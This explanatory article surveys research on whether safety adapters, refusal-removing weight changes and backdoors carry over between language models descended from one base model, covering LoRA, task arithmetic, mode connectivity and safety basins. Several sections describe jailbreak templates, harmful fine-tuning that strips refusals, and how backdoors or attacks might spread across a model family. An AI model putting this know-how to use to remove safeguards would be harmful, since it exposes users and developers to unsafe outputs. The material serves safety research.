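# Transfer of safety adapters, refusal-removing changes and backdoors between models that share a base

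## What are base models, descendants and adapters, and what counts as transfer?

A language model is a fixed sequence of calculations together with its weights, the billions of numbers that those calculations use. Pretraining sets the weights by training the network to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. Even a fairly small model, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, took 1.46 million hours of processor time on high-end chips to train, according to its model card. Most developers therefore start from weights that somebody else has released. A pretrained model used as a starting point is called a base model. A descendant is a model made from it by further training, by editing the weights, or by merging, which combines the weights of several models without further training.

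Descendants of a base model start from the same weights, so a developer can take a change made to one and try it on another. The change might make the model safer, or remove its refusals so that it complies with harmful requests it used to turn down. It might also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. A change transfers if it has the same effect on the second model as on the first. If changes transfer reliably, a single safety fix or attack could work on a whole family of models.

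### A family tree

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, along with an official Instruct version, after pretraining the base model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta made the Instruct version with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Both methods are part of post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, reason and refuse harmful requests.

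Outside developers built on both versions. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, started from the base and did its own post-training in three stages, saving the weights after each as a checkpoint. The results are on the model card for *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B-v1* (2025) is one generation further from the base, because NVIDIA started from Meta's Instruct version. It trained that version further for reasoning, chat and tool use, then merged two of the resulting checkpoints into the final model.

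These models share a base but differ in safety. Ai2 measured an average score of 85.5 across six safety tests for its final model and 75.2 for Meta's Instruct version. Ai2's first-stage checkpoint scored 93.1, so safety fell by almost eight points during later stages that improved the model's overall average. Any claim about transfer to "Tülu 3" therefore has to specify the checkpoint.

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights, uses labels to track such families. Its *Hub documentation* lists four ways a model can relate to its base: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version (the same model stored at lower numerical precision). These labels can be missing. In *Add `base_model` metadata*, for example, a Hugging Face staff member, sbrandeis, proposed adding the label that marks Meta's Instruct version as a fine-tune of the 8B base. Where labels exist, a family tree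 can be deep, and the one for an IBM Granite model in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) has 147 members over five generations. Of the base model's eighteen children, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized versions.

Laufer and colleagues call two models siblings when both come from the same immediate parent. For questions about weights, it is more useful to count any two descendants of one base model as siblings, however many steps separate them from it. By this definition, Tülu 3 is a sibling of both Meta's Instruct version and Nemotron Nano.

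The direction of transfer matters. Suppose the base model has weights θ, Meta's post-training changed them to θ + P, and the Allen Institute's changed them to θ + T.

- From parent to child, a developer makes a change Δ on θ and uses it on θ + P. It now acts alongside P, which did not exist when the developer made it.
- From child to parent, the developer makes Δ on θ + P and uses it on θ. Anything in P that Δ relied on is gone. A change that switches off refusals in the Instruct version, for instance, has little to switch off in a base model that never learned to refuse.
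- Between siblings, the developer makes Δ on θ + P and uses it on θ + T, so both problems arise at once.

### Weight changes and low-rank adapters

A weight change is the weights after an edit or a training run minus the weights before it. McClendon (2026) writes it as τ = θ − θ₀ in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. McClendon and others who merge models call it a task vector because they can add it to a model, subtract it or scale it like any other vector. A safety vector is a task vector meant to make a model safer when added.

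Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every weight, so Δ is as large as the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller form, low-rank adaptation, which has since become the usual kind of adapter (a small file of added parameters that changes a frozen model). Their method leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns two thin matrices whose product is the change:

W′ = W + BA

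If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number that the developer picks. A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 4096 = 32,768 parameters each, or 65,536 in total, which is about 0.4% of the original. Developers often adapt only some of a model's matrices, which makes the share for the whole model even smaller. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

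The product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix and can alter every entry of W. Given an input vector x, the layer computes Wx as before and adds BAx, which in practice is also scaled by a constant. Multiplying by A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, and multiplying by B turns those eight into 4,096 outputs. A rank-8 adapter therefore responds to only eight directions in the layer's input and changes the output along only eight directions. Training begins with B at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original.

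Adding BA to W requires only that the two matrices have the same number of rows and columns, whichever model W comes from. Descendants that keep their base model's architecture also keep its matrix shapes, so an adapter made for Meta's Instruct version will load on Tülu 3 without an error message. Successful loading shows only that the shapes match, because the adapter would load equally well on a model of identical design pretrained from different random starting weights, where there is no reason to expect the eight directions it reads to carry the same information.

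*Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to translate adapters between model families as different as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It assumes that an adapter fine-tuned on one model cannot be applied directly to another without retraining. That is a sensible default for models with different bases, but it is too strong for models that share a base, because the shared starting weights can leave the relevant directions roughly in place.

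### Four things that can carry over

Reports that a behaviour "transfers" between models can refer to quite different events. When a weight change transfers, somebody copies numbers from one model into another without training the second model.

Activation directions act on a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a text, rather than on its weights. Adding a fixed vector to the activations can shift the model's behaviour while leaving the weights unchanged. The best-known example is the refusal direction, whose strength affects whether a model refuses. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, computed one by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts. A direction found in one model can be tried in another if their activations have the same number of dimensions.

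An attack prompt is only text, so it can be sent to any model, related or not. Lowet and Kurzeja took two jailbreak templates (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals) from a public collection and tried them on the Instruct version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. The templates drew harmful answers to 56% of requests. That figure is a poor estimate of how often such prompts transfer, since the two templates were the ones that had shown some success in a pilot run. But the result means that a prompt working on two sibling models is weak evidence that their weights have anything in common.

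Finally, traits may pass through training data, when one model learns from text that another generated. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 partly on outputs from other developers' models, including Qwen 2.5, and NVIDIA used answers generated by a variety of models. In this case the developer copies no weights, and the second model has to learn the trait in training.

One experiment can involve more than one of these. Lowet and Kurzeja had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents showing conduct in line with the company's published principles for its models. They trained a small adapter on those documents using the Qwen base model, then attached the adapter unchanged to the Instruct version. The adapter learned the principles from training data, so only the second step, which applies the adapter's weight changes to the Instruct version, tests transfer between related models.

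### A fair test

To find out whether an adapter has transferred, a researcher needs to measure the target model in four conditions:

1. the target alone;
2. the target with the moved adapter;
3. the target with an adapter trained on it directly, by the same method;
4. the target with a random weight change of equal size.

Comparing the first two shows the transferred adapter's effect. The directly trained adapter shows how large that effect could have been, and so how much was lost in the transfer. For image models, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise compares transferred style adapters with directly trained ones and with the model that has no adapter.

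The random change tests whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. McClendon built suitable random adapters for a different purpose, to check whether two task vectors were more similar in direction than chance would produce. Some had the same shapes as the trained adapters. A stricter version also matched how each trained adapter's strength was spread over its directions.

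A placebo adapter, trained by the same recipe on uninformative data, is a stricter comparison than random numbers, which lack the regularities that any training run leaves behind. It can have a large effect of its own. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) trained adapters on records of AI agents at work and made its placebo by shuffling the agents' outputs between examples in the same records. On held-out tasks, the placebo scored 0.227 below the model with no adapter. Lowet and Kurzeja used a gentler control, training on documents produced by a near-identical process from a handbook about careful work with no ethical content. Their control adapters raised the success of the two jailbreak templates by 37 to 44 percentage points and lowered the success of requests reworded into the past tense by 19 to 24 points. Without a control, a researcher who tested only the past-tense requests might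 have credited the content of the main experiment's documents for an improvement that careful-work advice also produced.

Each condition calls for three kinds of measurement. One is harmful compliance, usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests (or, for a backdoor, of triggered inputs) that produce the unwanted output. This rate depends on the model, the attack and the grader. With no added defence, the Instruct version of Qwen3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 24% of requests under the weakest attack that Lowet and Kurzeja used and to 99% under a conversation that escalated over many turns. Their grader counted an answer only if it was specific and convincing, and a looser standard would have produced higher rates.

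A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the second measurement is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest measures this with 250 safe prompts that sound alarming, and OR-Bench-Hard with 1,319 harmless prompts that look toxic. Their results can differ widely. The same Qwen model refused 5% of the XSTest prompts and 76% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

The third is capability, because a model that produces only gibberish is also harmless. A single benchmark may miss the damage. When Lowet and Kurzeja attached the adapters trained on Anthropic's principles, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by about 6 points, while the pass rate on programming tasks fell by 21 to 27 points from 46%.

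### Retained effect

A single number can summarise how much of a change survives the move. Let m be the measured behaviour, such as attack success rate, and let A now stand for the original model and B for the new one (they are no longer the two matrices of an adapter). The retained effect is

R = [m(B + Δ) − m(B)] / [m(A + Δ) − m(A)]

Suppose an adapter cuts attack success from 60% to 20% on A and from 50% to 20% on B (these figures are invented). Then R = −30 / −40 = 0.75, so three quarters of the effect carries over to B. An R of 0 would mean that the adapter has no effect on B, and a negative R would mean that it raises attack success there.

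The ratio R is misleading when B has little room to change. If B starts at 6% and the adapter brings it down to 2%, R is only 0.1, although the adapter has removed two thirds of B's harmful answers. Even an adapter that removed all of them would only give an R of 0.15. Refusal-removing changes have the same problem when B already complies with most harmful requests. R is also unstable when Δ barely affects A, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

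Lowet and Kurzeja dealt with a related problem in their tests of harmful actions by AI agents. They scored a scenario only if the unmodified model's rate of misbehavior was above 5 percentage points, high enough for a reduction to show. Another approach is to divide the moved adapter's effect on B by the effect on B of the directly trained adapter from the third condition. Both effects are measured from the same starting model, so they have the same room to change.

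## Why can a weight change made on one model work on its sibling?

A weight change is a list of billions of small adjustments, such as raising one weight by 0.0003. It works on a second model only if the weight in each position does roughly the same job in both models.

A weight change made on one model can work on its sibling because both inherit the same ordering of units from their base model. The units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order. Anyone can shuffle them, rearrange the incoming and outgoing weights to match, and get different weights that compute exactly the same function. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and Song and Zheng (2026) note in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a simple network with L hidden layers of n units has (n!)^L equivalent versions. Each pretraining run settles on one of these versions more or less by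 accident, so a weight change usually doesn't transfer between models pretrained separately. Fine-tuning starts from the order that pretraining fixed, and its changes are generally too small to disturb it.

A shared order makes transfer possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular change will work on a particular sibling. That also depends on how far apart the two models' weights have moved and how the behaviour varies in the region of weight space around them. Much of what researchers know about that region comes from moving in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and checking whether the models along the way still work.

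### Linear mode connectivity

Take two trained networks with weights W₁ and W₂ and mix them in varying proportions:

W(α) = (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂, with α running from 0 to 1

Each value of α gives a complete network, and a researcher can measure its loss L (the quantity that training reduces) or its error rate. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two ends:

barrier = max over α of L(W(α)) − ½[L(W₁) + L(W₂)]

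If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. People often say such networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of weight space where the loss stays low.

The formula comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured error at 30 points on each line and counted a barrier below 2% as no barrier. *BUMP* (2026) still uses the formula, but requires the two ends to have about the same loss. Siblings often don't, and then the definition of the barrier matters. Song and Zheng subtract the larger of the two end losses instead of the average. If two models have error rates of 10% and 14% and the worst mixture has 15%, subtracting the average gives a barrier of 3 points, while subtracting the larger gives 1 point.

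Frankle and colleagues studied when in training a network's final destination becomes fixed. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with the data in a different random order. They then measured the barrier between the results, which is the rise in error along the straight line between the two sets of weights. When they made the copies at the very start, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, even though both copies had begun with identical weights. When they copied ResNet-20 after 3% of its training, or the larger ResNet-50 after 20%, the barrier disappeared. To check whether this was only because later copies had less time to drift apart, they also gave every copy of two of the networks a full-length training run, and the barriers were the same.

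For most of these networks, the copies therefore had to share some training as well as their starting weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base share all of pretraining.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested that case directly. They fine-tuned image classifiers from the same pretrained weights on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and sketches, and trained others on the same data from random weights. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned models, but clear barriers between two models trained from scratch, even when those two started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pair also represented images similarly. On chest X-rays, a standard similarity score for a middle layer was 0.61 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.0004 for the pair trained from scratch.

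The two fine-tuned models were also closer together than the two trained from scratch. On photographs, the straight-line distance was 193 between the fine-tuned models and 815 between those trained from scratch. On chest X-rays the difference was much smaller, 200 against 255, so distance alone probably doesn't explain why one pair connects and the other does not.

### Task arithmetic

Averaging two models only explores the line between them. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, went beyond it. They added a task vector τ to a model, or subtracted it:

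θ_new = θ + λτ

Here λ is a scaling factor that they chose using held-out data. Subtracting a task's vector made a model much worse at that task. In the largest of three image models, accuracy on the targeted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over eight tasks, while accuracy on an unrelated control task fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. They also fine-tuned a language model, GPT-2 Large, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction.

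Ilharco and colleagues' experiments with addition are more relevant here. In the sum θ + τ₁ + τ₂, θ + τ₁ is a model fine-tuned on the first task, and τ₂ is a change they had made on the base θ. Adding τ₂ therefore tests transfer from parent to child, though they did not present it that way. With pairs of image tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. With all eight vectors, it kept 91.2%. These figures slightly overstate transfer, because the researchers could tune λ using the combined model's performance on validation data.

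They also took task vectors from 427 compatible checkpoints of T5-base, a text model, that other people had posted on Hugging Face. They added each one to their own fine-tuned versions and kept the best for each of four tasks. The average score rose only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6.

Vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other, and Ilharco and colleagues speculated that this is why they interfere so little. McClendon similarly found a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) between the task vectors of two Qwen3-8B models, one trained by reinforcement learning on easier software-agent tasks and the other on harder ones. Merging the two matched a model trained on both sets of tasks. But all of the trained models completed between 12% and 16% of the 168 test tasks, so only a large difference would have shown up.

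Every experiment in Ilharco and colleagues' work used models from one pretrained start. Song and Zheng's survey treats that as the single most important condition for merging language models. Part of their reasoning is a standard bound on how much worse the average of two models can be than the models themselves:

L(½(θ₁ + θ₂)) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

K is the greatest curvature of the loss, meaning the fastest its slope can change, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models. Fine-tuned siblings tend to be close together, which keeps the right-hand side small. They also have their units in the same order. For models with different pretraining, researchers first have to find a reordering that lines the units up.

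Song and Zheng caution that siblings fine-tuned with very different settings can end up in separate sub-basins within the larger shared basin, and that nobody has explained why the basin around a large pretrained language model is wide enough to hold so many unrelated fine-tunes. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) also treats a large pretrained model as a promising place to average weights, without any guarantee that two arbitrary fine-tuned checkpoints will merge safely. In practice, people rely on the shared basin anyway. For example, *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses it to justify blending an Instruct model with a Thinking one.

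### The first-order argument

A little calculus makes the case for transfer more precise. Let m be some measure of behaviour, such as the average probability that a model refuses a harmful request. Let A be the model on which somebody made the change Δ, B the sibling that receives it, and D = B − A the drift between them. The effect of the change at B is m(B + Δ) − m(B). If Δ is small, then

m(B + Δ) − m(B) ≈ ∇m(B)·Δ

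The gradient ∇m(B) lists how fast m rises as each weight rises. The dot means multiplying each entry by the change in that weight and adding up the results. At A, the same reasoning gives ∇m(A)·Δ. The two effects therefore differ by about

[∇m(B) − ∇m(A)]·Δ

so the question becomes how much the gradient changes on the way from A to B. Curvature measures exactly that. If the curvature of m is nowhere greater than K, the gradient can change by at most K‖D‖, and so

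|effect at B − effect at A| ≤ K × ‖D‖ × ‖Δ‖

Dividing by the effect at A limits how far the retained effect R can stray from 1, its value when nothing is lost:

|R − 1| ≤ K‖D‖‖Δ‖ / |effect at A|

A change transfers well if the siblings are close, the behaviour varies smoothly between them, and the change has a large effect for its size. Making Δ bigger doesn't help much, since to a first approximation the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor.

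Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect trained changes to be efficient. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* shows that if a developer fine-tunes A by taking one plain gradient step on the whole dataset, the task vector is exactly −η∇L(A), where η is the step size. This vector points in the direction that reduces the loss at A fastest. It changes the loss at B by about −η∇L(B)·∇L(A), so it helps B as long as the gradients at A and B are less than 90 degrees apart. Longer training adds errors that depend on curvature, but in their tests on image tasks, the gradients from the first five passes through the data all had a cosine above 0.8 with the gradient from the first pass. The exact result doesn't hold for the Adam family of optimisers, which most language model developers use, although Zhou and colleagues expect the intuition to still apply.

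The same formula shows how a change can raise B's loss. Suppose the gradient of the loss at B is (2, −1) and the change is (−0.1, −0.3). The first entry lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.3, for a net rise of 0.1. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, fix this by estimating the signs of B's gradient from a handful of labelled examples and removing every entry of the change that would raise the loss according to those signs. In the example they would keep −0.1 and drop −0.3. They designed the method for models with different pretraining, where such entries are a bigger problem, but the arithmetic allows them between siblings too.

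The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The same position has to mean the same thing in both models. Otherwise D is mostly a record of the different order of their units.
- The measure has to be smooth. An attack success rate is a count of passes and failures, so it can stay put while the underlying probabilities shift and then jump.
- The curvature has to be moderate over the whole region spanned by the drift and the change, including the corner B + Δ. Nobody knows K for a large language model, and the worst value may be far above the typical one.

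Real fine-tuning changes weights too much for a first-order approximation to be accurate, but this is less of a problem than it looks. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They added eight task vectors to a model and compared the result with a linearised copy, for which the first-order formula is exact. In the smallest model, the real network averaged 71.4% on the eight tasks and the linearised copy 57.1%. So task arithmetic was benefiting from effects that the first-order formula leaves out.

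But transfer doesn't require the formula to be accurate. Written out in full, the difference between the two effects is

m(A + D + Δ) − m(A + D) − m(A + Δ) + m(A)

which is zero whenever the drift and the change contribute separately to m, however sharply m curves along either of them alone. Only their interaction matters. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the other side. The condition that makes task arithmetic work, they argue, is "weight disentanglement": each task vector changes the network's output only on its own task's inputs. They found that pretraining produces this property and that randomly initialised networks lack it. It also weakened as they scaled the vectors up.

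Their definition applies to tasks whose inputs don't overlap, such as photographs of cars and handwritten digits. A safety change and a sibling's chat training both affect how the model answers users' requests, so they may well interact more than changes trained on cars and digits do.

### A toy example

Consider a "model" with only two weights, x and y, and the behaviour

m(x, y) = x + xy/2

Let the original model A be at (0, 0) and the change be Δ = (1, 0), which raises x by one. At A, the effect is m(1, 0) − m(0, 0) = 1. The second weight, y, scales the effect of the first, so the same change has an effect of 1 + y/2 at any point (x, y). The curvature is ½ everywhere, so the effect at B can differ from the effect at A by at most half the distance between the two models.

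| Position of sibling B | Effect of Δ at B | Largest difference from A that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| (0, −2) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, −3) | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The bound limits only the worst case, and drift can keep, strengthen, cancel or reverse an effect. The change works perfectly on the sibling at (3, 0), although that sibling has moved further than the one at (0, −2), because drift along x doesn't interact with the change.

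### Why a low barrier is not enough

The change does nothing on the sibling at (0, −2), although both of the usual diagnostics make the pair look ideal. Along the straight line from A to that sibling, x is zero, so m is zero the whole way and there is no barrier. The drift is also at a right angle to the change, so their cosine is zero.

The barrier test for linear mode connectivity covers models on the line between A and B, whereas the transfer test uses B + Δ, which is usually off that line.

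The loss barrier may also fail to reflect differences in refusals or backdoors, because researchers usually compute it from the average loss on ordinary data. Harmful requests may make up a tiny share of that data, and a backdoor's trigger may never occur in it. Two siblings can have the same loss, and no barrier between them, while one refuses a dangerous request and the other answers it.

Even the flat line isn't guaranteed. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied text classifiers that all started from the same BERT model, an early language model from Google. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of a new output layer. The models did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their results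 differed on trick questions. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer", but a classifier that relies on shared words will say it does.

Juneja and colleagues took the five best and the five worst models on questions of this kind and measured the barriers between them. The best models connected to each other, and so did the worst, but large barriers separated the two groups, even when the researchers measured loss on ordinary sentences. They also found separate groups on two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and judging grammar. More training didn't bring the groups together. Some models near the boundary crossed it, while those deep inside a basin became more firmly stuck there.

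This contradicts results from image classifiers, where fine-tuning from one base always seemed to lead to one basin. Models in different basins had also learned different rules for the same task, which links the geometry to behaviour. A change that corrects the word-matching rule in one model would have much less to correct in a model that never learned it. However, the new output layer started from different random values in each run, so these siblings did not share quite all of their starting weights. Most descendants of today's language models, by contrast, keep the base model's output layer.

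*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) proposes more generally that if no straight low-loss line connects two models, even after reordering their units, they must rely on different mechanisms. Song and Zheng describe the work as showing that connected models share mechanisms, but that is the converse and doesn't follow. A loss barrier between two siblings is therefore a warning sign that their mechanisms may differ, while the absence of one is only weak evidence that they share mechanisms.

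In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Qin, Qian and colleagues trained copies of T5 either by updating all the weights or by inserting small trainable modules, called adapters, and freezing the rest. Performance stayed good along the straight line between the weights of fully fine-tuned copies, even when the researchers added different random noise to the pretrained weights beforehand. Between adapters that started from different random values, performance fell sharply midway along the straight line, though a curved path with good performance still existed.

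This is more of a problem for averaging two adapters than for attaching one adapter to a sibling. Attaching an adapter leaves its weights intact, and they only have to match the frozen model underneath.

### What happens when the base model is trained further

The base model changes when its developer continues pretraining it. Much of the same group studied this in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (Qin, Qian and colleagues, 2023). They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, in that order, for 12,500 steps each. This produced a chain of five models, counting the original. They then fine-tuned the original for two classification tasks and applied the resulting weight changes, unaltered, to the later models.

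For both full weight changes and adapters, performance fell quickly at first and then levelled off. It stayed well above the score of the later model without any task training, so the old changes kept part of their effect through all four rounds. That baseline is low, though, since a model with no training on a classification task is unlikely to do it well.

They also measured connectivity by fine-tuning the original and an updated model on the same task and evaluating 25 mixtures of their weights. Performance dipped only slightly midway between the two models, and the dip hardly grew as the further pretraining went on. For comparison, they pretrained a new RoBERTa from scratch, and with that model performance collapsed midway. So in a real model too, the siblings stayed connected even though a change moved directly between them had lost part of its effect.

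The content of the further training mattered more than the amount. Of the four updated models, the fourth worked best with the old changes, although it had trained the longest. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because the news it had last trained on resembles RoBERTa's original training data. The dip between the original and the second model, which had just trained on Amazon reviews, was larger than the dip between the original and the fourth. In terms of the toy example, some directions of drift interfere with a change more than others, and a model can drift back.

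*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports a more direct test on mathematics. The experiment used checkpoints from a single pretraining run as stand-ins for successive releases. Each was fine-tuned on the same 220,000 worked problems, and the resulting weight changes were transferred between them. Transfer worked best when the two checkpoints were close together and linearly connected. This fits the first-order argument, whereas connectivity alone would not account for the role of distance.

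### What the width of a basin can guarantee

A guarantee of transfer would need a bound that doesn't depend on an unknown curvature. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, derive one from how well a model tolerates random noise. They call a model's tolerance a σ-basin for a benchmark if adding independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight barely changes the model's score on that benchmark, on average.

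Now let p be the average score of the noisy model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and move the model's weights by any D whatsoever. The average score of the noisy model at the new position is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖D‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof works because averaging over noise blurs the landscape, and a blurred landscape can't have cliffs. It holds even if the original score is a jumpy count of passes and failures, which the first-order argument can't handle.

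Chen and colleagues studied how much fine-tuning can damage a model, but their result also applies to transfer, because B + Δ equals (A + Δ) + D. The change already works on A + Δ, and the guarantee limits how much of the behaviour can disappear when that model drifts by D. The wider the basin around A + Δ, the more drift the behaviour can survive. This applies to refusal-removing changes and backdoors as well as safety fixes.

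The guarantee covers only a tiny distance. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, the paper reports a basin with σ = 0.003 and p of at least 0.9 on a test of whether the model responds safely to harmful requests. If the weights move by a total distance of 0.003, the formula guarantees a score of 0.61. At 0.006 it guarantees only 0.24. These distances combine the changes to all of the model's weights, so a typical change of one ten-millionth per weight moves the model by more than 0.008, which lowers the guaranteed score to below 0.1. Almost any real fine-tuning run moves a model further than that.

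The random noise moves the weights much further than the guaranteed distance. With a standard deviation of 0.003 on each of seven billion weights, its total length is about 250, and the model still works. The guaranteed distance is so much shorter because it has to hold in the worst direction as well as the typical one. Chen and colleagues found that a short step in the worst direction destroyed every capability they measured.

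The effect on a sibling therefore depends on where its drift lies between those extremes. Chen and colleagues looked at three directions of drift from Qwen2.5-7B. In the direction of an official version that its developer had trained further, safety held up about as well as it did in random directions. The safe range was narrower and had steeper edges in the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with no obviously harmful content. Safety collapsed quickly in the direction of fine-tuning on harmful requests, while scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

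## Where does safety sit in the weights, and do siblings share it?

Researchers have taken two approaches to finding out why a model loses its safety when its weights drift in some directions but not in others. Some vary the weights and record where the model stops refusing. Others search the activations for the signal that makes a model refuse, then check whether related models share it.

### The safety basin

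Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, mapped the surroundings of four chat models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They drew a random direction d, scaled it so that its part in each layer was as large as that layer's own weights, and moved the model along it in small steps:

θ(α) = θ + αd

With this scaling, α = 0.1 means a change one tenth the size of the weights. At each step, the researchers gave the altered model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal phrase.

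In all four models, attack success stayed close to its starting level for some distance from the original weights and then rose sharply, almost like a step. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the safety basin. Capability, by contrast, is highest at the original weights and declines gradually from there. The models still wrote fluent text where attack success was high, so the jump isn't just the result of gibberish that contains no refusal phrases.

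The models' basins differed more than their ordinary safety scores did. On all 520 AdvBench requests, attack success was 0.19% for Llama 2 (a single request), 0.38% for Llama 3, 1.15% for Mistral and 2.5% for Vicuna. Peng and colleagues averaged each model's safety margin over random changes of up to half the size of its weights. Llama 3 had the highest average, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. Two models that look equally safe can therefore tolerate quite different amounts of change to their weights. Larger models also had wider basins.

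Peng and colleagues also measured safety along the straight line in weight space from the Llama 2 base model to its chat version. Safety was flat near the chat model. This surprised them, because a little harmful fine-tuning is known to break such models, and they had expected safety to fall off sharply around the chat model. When they used the chat model's prompt format, the base model sometimes repeated the safety instructions in it, and the phrase detector counted this as a refusal, so refusal rates for base models should be read with some caution.

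Jailbreak prompts were much more fragile than safety. Small random changes to the weights sharply lowered the success of prompts that other researchers had developed against Llama 2 and Vicuna. An attack prompt may fail on a close sibling only because it depended on the first model's exact weights.

### The narrow directions

Training moves real siblings in particular directions rather than at random. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at two of these directions. One is the alignment direction, defined as the weights of the aligned chat model minus those of its unaligned base. The other is the weight change from fine-tuning on harmful examples. Llama 2 stayed safe when its weights moved far along the alignment direction but quickly became unsafe when they moved along the harmful one. The researchers call this shape a narrow safety basin.

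The long safe stretch is partly to be expected, because moving forward along the alignment direction adds more of the training that made the model safe. Moving backward far enough leads to the base model, which lacks that training.

Yang and colleagues treat everything at right angles to the alignment direction as potentially harmful. As evidence, they report an average cosine of 0.0006 between the harmful and alignment directions, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. This is weak support, because almost any two directions are nearly at right angles in a space with billions of dimensions. Peng and colleagues' formula, √(2/πn) for n weights, gives an expected cosine of about 0.00001 for two random directions in a seven-billion-weight model. Yang and colleagues' random baseline is far higher, perhaps because they computed it over smaller pieces of the model.

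The random directions that Peng and colleagues tried on the same Llama 2 chat model must also have been almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, yet safety held along them for a good distance. So being perpendicular to alignment doesn't make a direction dangerous. The better-supported claim is that safety drops steeply along the particular directions of harmful fine-tuning, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues found in Qwen.

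The idea still led to a useful training method. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 1,000 examples, of which 0–20% were harmful, and penalised the part of each update outside the alignment direction. Unsafe answers averaged 4.1%, against 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the intended task was about the same (83.8% against 83.3%). Some of this benefit may come from the penalty keeping updates small in general.

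### Does safety have its own subspace?

If a few directions in weight space carried safety and nothing else, a developer could easily transfer it by copying that part of the weights into any sibling, without changing what the sibling had learned since. Some results suggest that safety is concentrated in this way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Wei and colleagues, who damaged a model's safety while preserving its usefulness by removing selected neurons and low-rank components. Safe LoRA, a repair method from the same year, projects adapters onto a subspace computed from the alignment direction.

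In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of how such a component could work. Most of it comes from a tiny language model, about three million weights in size, that they trained on an artificial language. Each input paired a task with an object, much as "design" can be paired with "bicycle" or "bomb", and the pairing determined whether the input was unsafe. Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe inputs with only a "null" token.

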